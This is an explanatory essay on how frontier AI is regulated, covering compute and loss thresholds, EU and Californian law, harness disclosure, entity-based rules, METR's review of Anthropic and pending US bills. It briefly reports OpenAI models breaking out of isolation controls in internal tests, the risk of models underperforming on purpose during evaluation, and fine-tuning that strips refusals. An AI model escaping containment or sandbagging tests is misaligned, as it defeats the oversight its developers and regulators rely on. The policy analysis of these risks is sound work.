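Lawmakers who base their rules on a model's weights have mostly used a *training-compute threshold*, which covers any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at 10^26. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, so a threshold can apply before there is a model to test.

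For pre-training, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters that each token uses and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Microsoft AI's network uses roughly 35 billion parameters for each of 30 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Post-training adds to that, but the main run alone falls short of both thresholds. By common outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023. The European threshold therefore covers GPT-4 but might not cover Microsoft AI's model, which is far better at programming.

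Anthropic published more direct evidence in December 2026. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. Anthropic has clarified that this includes post-training, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there noted that Mythos and Fable could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most". If they did, California's threshold still covers the strongest models but misses many of those just behind them.

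Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks the company trains more efficiently than its rivals.

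Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) uses Epoch AI's approach of combining the trend in capabilities with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from better software. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations to reach today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for only about 15 months of progress.

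The threshold could remain useful against small developers for longer than this arithmetic implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so a company with a tenth of the computing power may not get the full sixfold gain.

### Counting loss instead

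Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs.

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A developer can shift the number by changing the training setup or the test format. And a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models illustrates the first drawback. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges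 many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Regulators couldn't apply one limit to every company, because each measures loss on its own code and only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

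A limit on capability scores would cover o3, but those scores depend on the harness, the tools and the tester's persistence. Compute and loss don't depend on these, but only because they don't measure what anyone can do with the model. Limits on compute or loss also do little once the weights are public, because fine-tuning a downloaded copy takes almost no compute compared with training the original model.

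### Model and system in European law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which is nearly the same as distinguishing weights from a deployed system. It defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. Its preamble says that models are essential components of AI systems but need other components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

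Models and systems are subject to different duties. A provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider also has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Duties on systems depend mainly on the intended use and are strictest for uses such as hiring and medical devices. If a company sells a hiring tool built on another developer's model, the company is responsible for meeting the duties on the tool, and the developer for those on the model.

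The duties on models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from August 2026. Most duties on high-risk systems had later dates or needed more preparation, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to say who a model's provider is, because it turns an old network into a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification. The threshold exempts the many small firms that adapt a model to their own documents.

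The guideline's one-third threshold is a poor guide to danger, however. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens to try to put hazardous knowledge back into their filtered networks. On Microsoft AI's network, that much fine-tuning would take about a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training computation, some 33,000 times less than the threshold. A few dozen examples can be enough to remove refusals. Changing the harness requires no training, yet moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard from about 42% to 78%. Writing such a harness for a coding agent doesn't make someone a model provider under this test, and an ordinary coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

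The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models closes part of the gap. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. For models with systemic risk, the Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, including suitable tools, scaffolding, computing budgets and fine-tuning. Under the Code, testers should at least match the abilities of realistic attackers and the developer's expected uses of the model, and guard against the model underperforming on purpose. The legal duty therefore applies to the model, although testers gather the evidence from systems they build around it.

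That approach seems right for dangerous capabilities. It works less well for showing that a product is safe, since the strongest test harness may be very different from the product. A rule about the deployed system covers the faulty router, the deleted reasoning and the badly chosen default. It doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, or one that a thief runs without the product's safeguards. It also applies to whoever sells the product, who often can't inspect the weights.

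### What should come with a score

Whatever the law says, a published score is more useful with a description of the system that earned it. Zhang and colleagues propose a *harness card* for this, a form with seven headings. Five of them match faults or differences that have already changed results:

| Heading | Some of what the card asks for | A result it would help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits | Agents that fail when they hit a limit |
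| Tools | Tool list, how errors appear | Starace's comparison, where one harness had a browser and the others a search tool |
| Context | Size limit, compression, memory | Nemotron models that change rank when the window is small |
| Scheduling | Retries, stopping rule | OpenCode runs that ended when a reply hit the length limit |
| Verification | Output parser, final check of the repair | OpenClaw's rise from 19.3% to 71.2% once its changes arrived in a usable form |

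The other two headings are observability, which covers logs and whether anyone can audit a failure, and governance, which covers permissions, secrets and the points where a person must approve an action.

The minimum fields omit several details that have mattered just as much: which snapshot of the weights the testers used, how much reasoning effort they allowed, which number format the server used and which classifiers were switched on. They also omit cost, though Zhang and colleagues' own figures show why it should be included. Moving from the barest harness to the fullest cut GPT-5.4's bill from $34.19 to $23.05 but raised GLM-5.1's from $12.54 to $21.39.

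A card describes a test without showing what each part contributed. For that, Zhang and colleagues want at least two models in each of two harnesses, with the tasks, settings and stopping rules held constant. One of the statistics they recommend for the interaction is *partial eta squared*:

η² = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error)

SS stands for a sum of squared deviations. In Zhang and colleagues' own nine-cell experiment, the interaction's sum of squares is about 32.6 and the error's, taken from the paired runs, is 3.0, so η² is 0.92. Disclosing that figure would be sound but could easily mislead. The match between model and harness accounts for 9% of the variance in scores, yet a hurried reader would conclude from η² that it explains almost everything. η² is high because the only error it counts is the tiny difference between two runs on the same 100 tasks. Zhang and colleagues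 warn that it runs high in small grids and should be reported with a measure of uncertainty.

Developers' system cards already give some of this information. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that some biological tests used an earlier snapshot. The mislabelled "without thinking" runs in earlier cards suggest that testers should copy such settings from the logs instead of relying on memory. OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills needs more detail. Without a list of the "right tools and access", outsiders can't check the claim or tell who else could get the same result.

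No general law requires anyone to fill in a harness card, but benchmark organisers could easily refuse entries without one. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure may not stop a company from picking the harness that gives its model the best score.

### Regulating the company

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A law could identify these companies by revenue or by spending on AI research.

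Much of the evidence about development favours regulating companies rather than individual models. A laboratory produces snapshots, specialists and helpful-only variants, so a rule about models has to say which of them count. Some dangers also arise before there is a product, as when OpenAI models broke through isolation controls during internal tests in July 2026. A company can keep records across several generations of a model, which is how OpenAI traced the goblins. It also has officers to question, money to pay fines and employees who may want to report a problem.

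But size is only a rough sign of danger. The rule would not cover a small group that had stolen a model's weights or spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model, and it might not cover a modest company with unusually good algorithms. Many harms also arise from how others deploy a model. Inspecting Anthropic would not reveal that a hospital had connected Claude to the wrong patient's records.

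If the law lets companies write their own standards, a duty to follow a published plan is easy to enforce, but a company can meet it by publishing a weaker plan. ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, counted three states with laws requiring frontier safety frameworks by August. In a companion piece, ARI complains that no law yet requires these practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them.

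### An outside look at Anthropic

The best recent example of examining a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

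METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was only 1.4 for models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

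METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A regulator who watched only the size of training runs would therefore have had no warning of it.

The cause is less certain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

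labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by 46%. If the company also doubles its research computing, the pace doubles. AI's share of that gain is 46% if we count labour first and 63% if we count computing first. The same difficulty arises when dividing a gain between a model and a harness, and here it affects policy. If Tadepalli is right, limits on a company's total research computing would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

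Readers can't settle the dispute from the published assessment, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information on more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a fair reason to redact evidence about how to build AI faster, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

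METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, and METR couldn't insist on completing it because it was there at Anthropic's invitation.

Access still revealed information that the public documents obscured. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from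 the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) goes further, promising outsiders employee-like access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how computing power is used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a way to audit the use of computing power. Companies would log every job with its chip-hours and purpose, and inspectors would check the log against the machines. Dean and Larsen estimate that extra measures could hold the audit's error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

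### American law in December 2026

SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the three approaches. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on the company, and the heavier ones apply only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents and may not punish whistleblowers who report serious dangers.

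The threshold still matters after a company qualifies, because the release reports and incident rules apply to models above it. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations could go on sale without the report that SB 53 requires for one trained with more. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. By September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on December 4. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

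| Proposal | Main object | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Model, through outside verifiers | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Model, at release | A licence before an advanced model goes out |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Model and developer | Government evaluators inside companies, tests before internal use, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

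The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, giving them a reason to consider a model's harness and permissions as well as its weights, even where no rule covers the harness or permissions. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, but a bipartisan draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

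Developers are lobbying over the details. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and says it arguably makes a dangerous release harder to block than it is today. Anthropic's support for a lower compute threshold is therefore weak evidence of how strict it wants the duties to be.

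The executive branch is acting without a statute. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria, so a developer cannot tell whether the administration objects to the weights, the safeguards or the company. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act would give such scrutiny a legal basis, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Ho and colleagues' estimate holds, the computing needed for any given capability will have fallen about fifteenfold by then.
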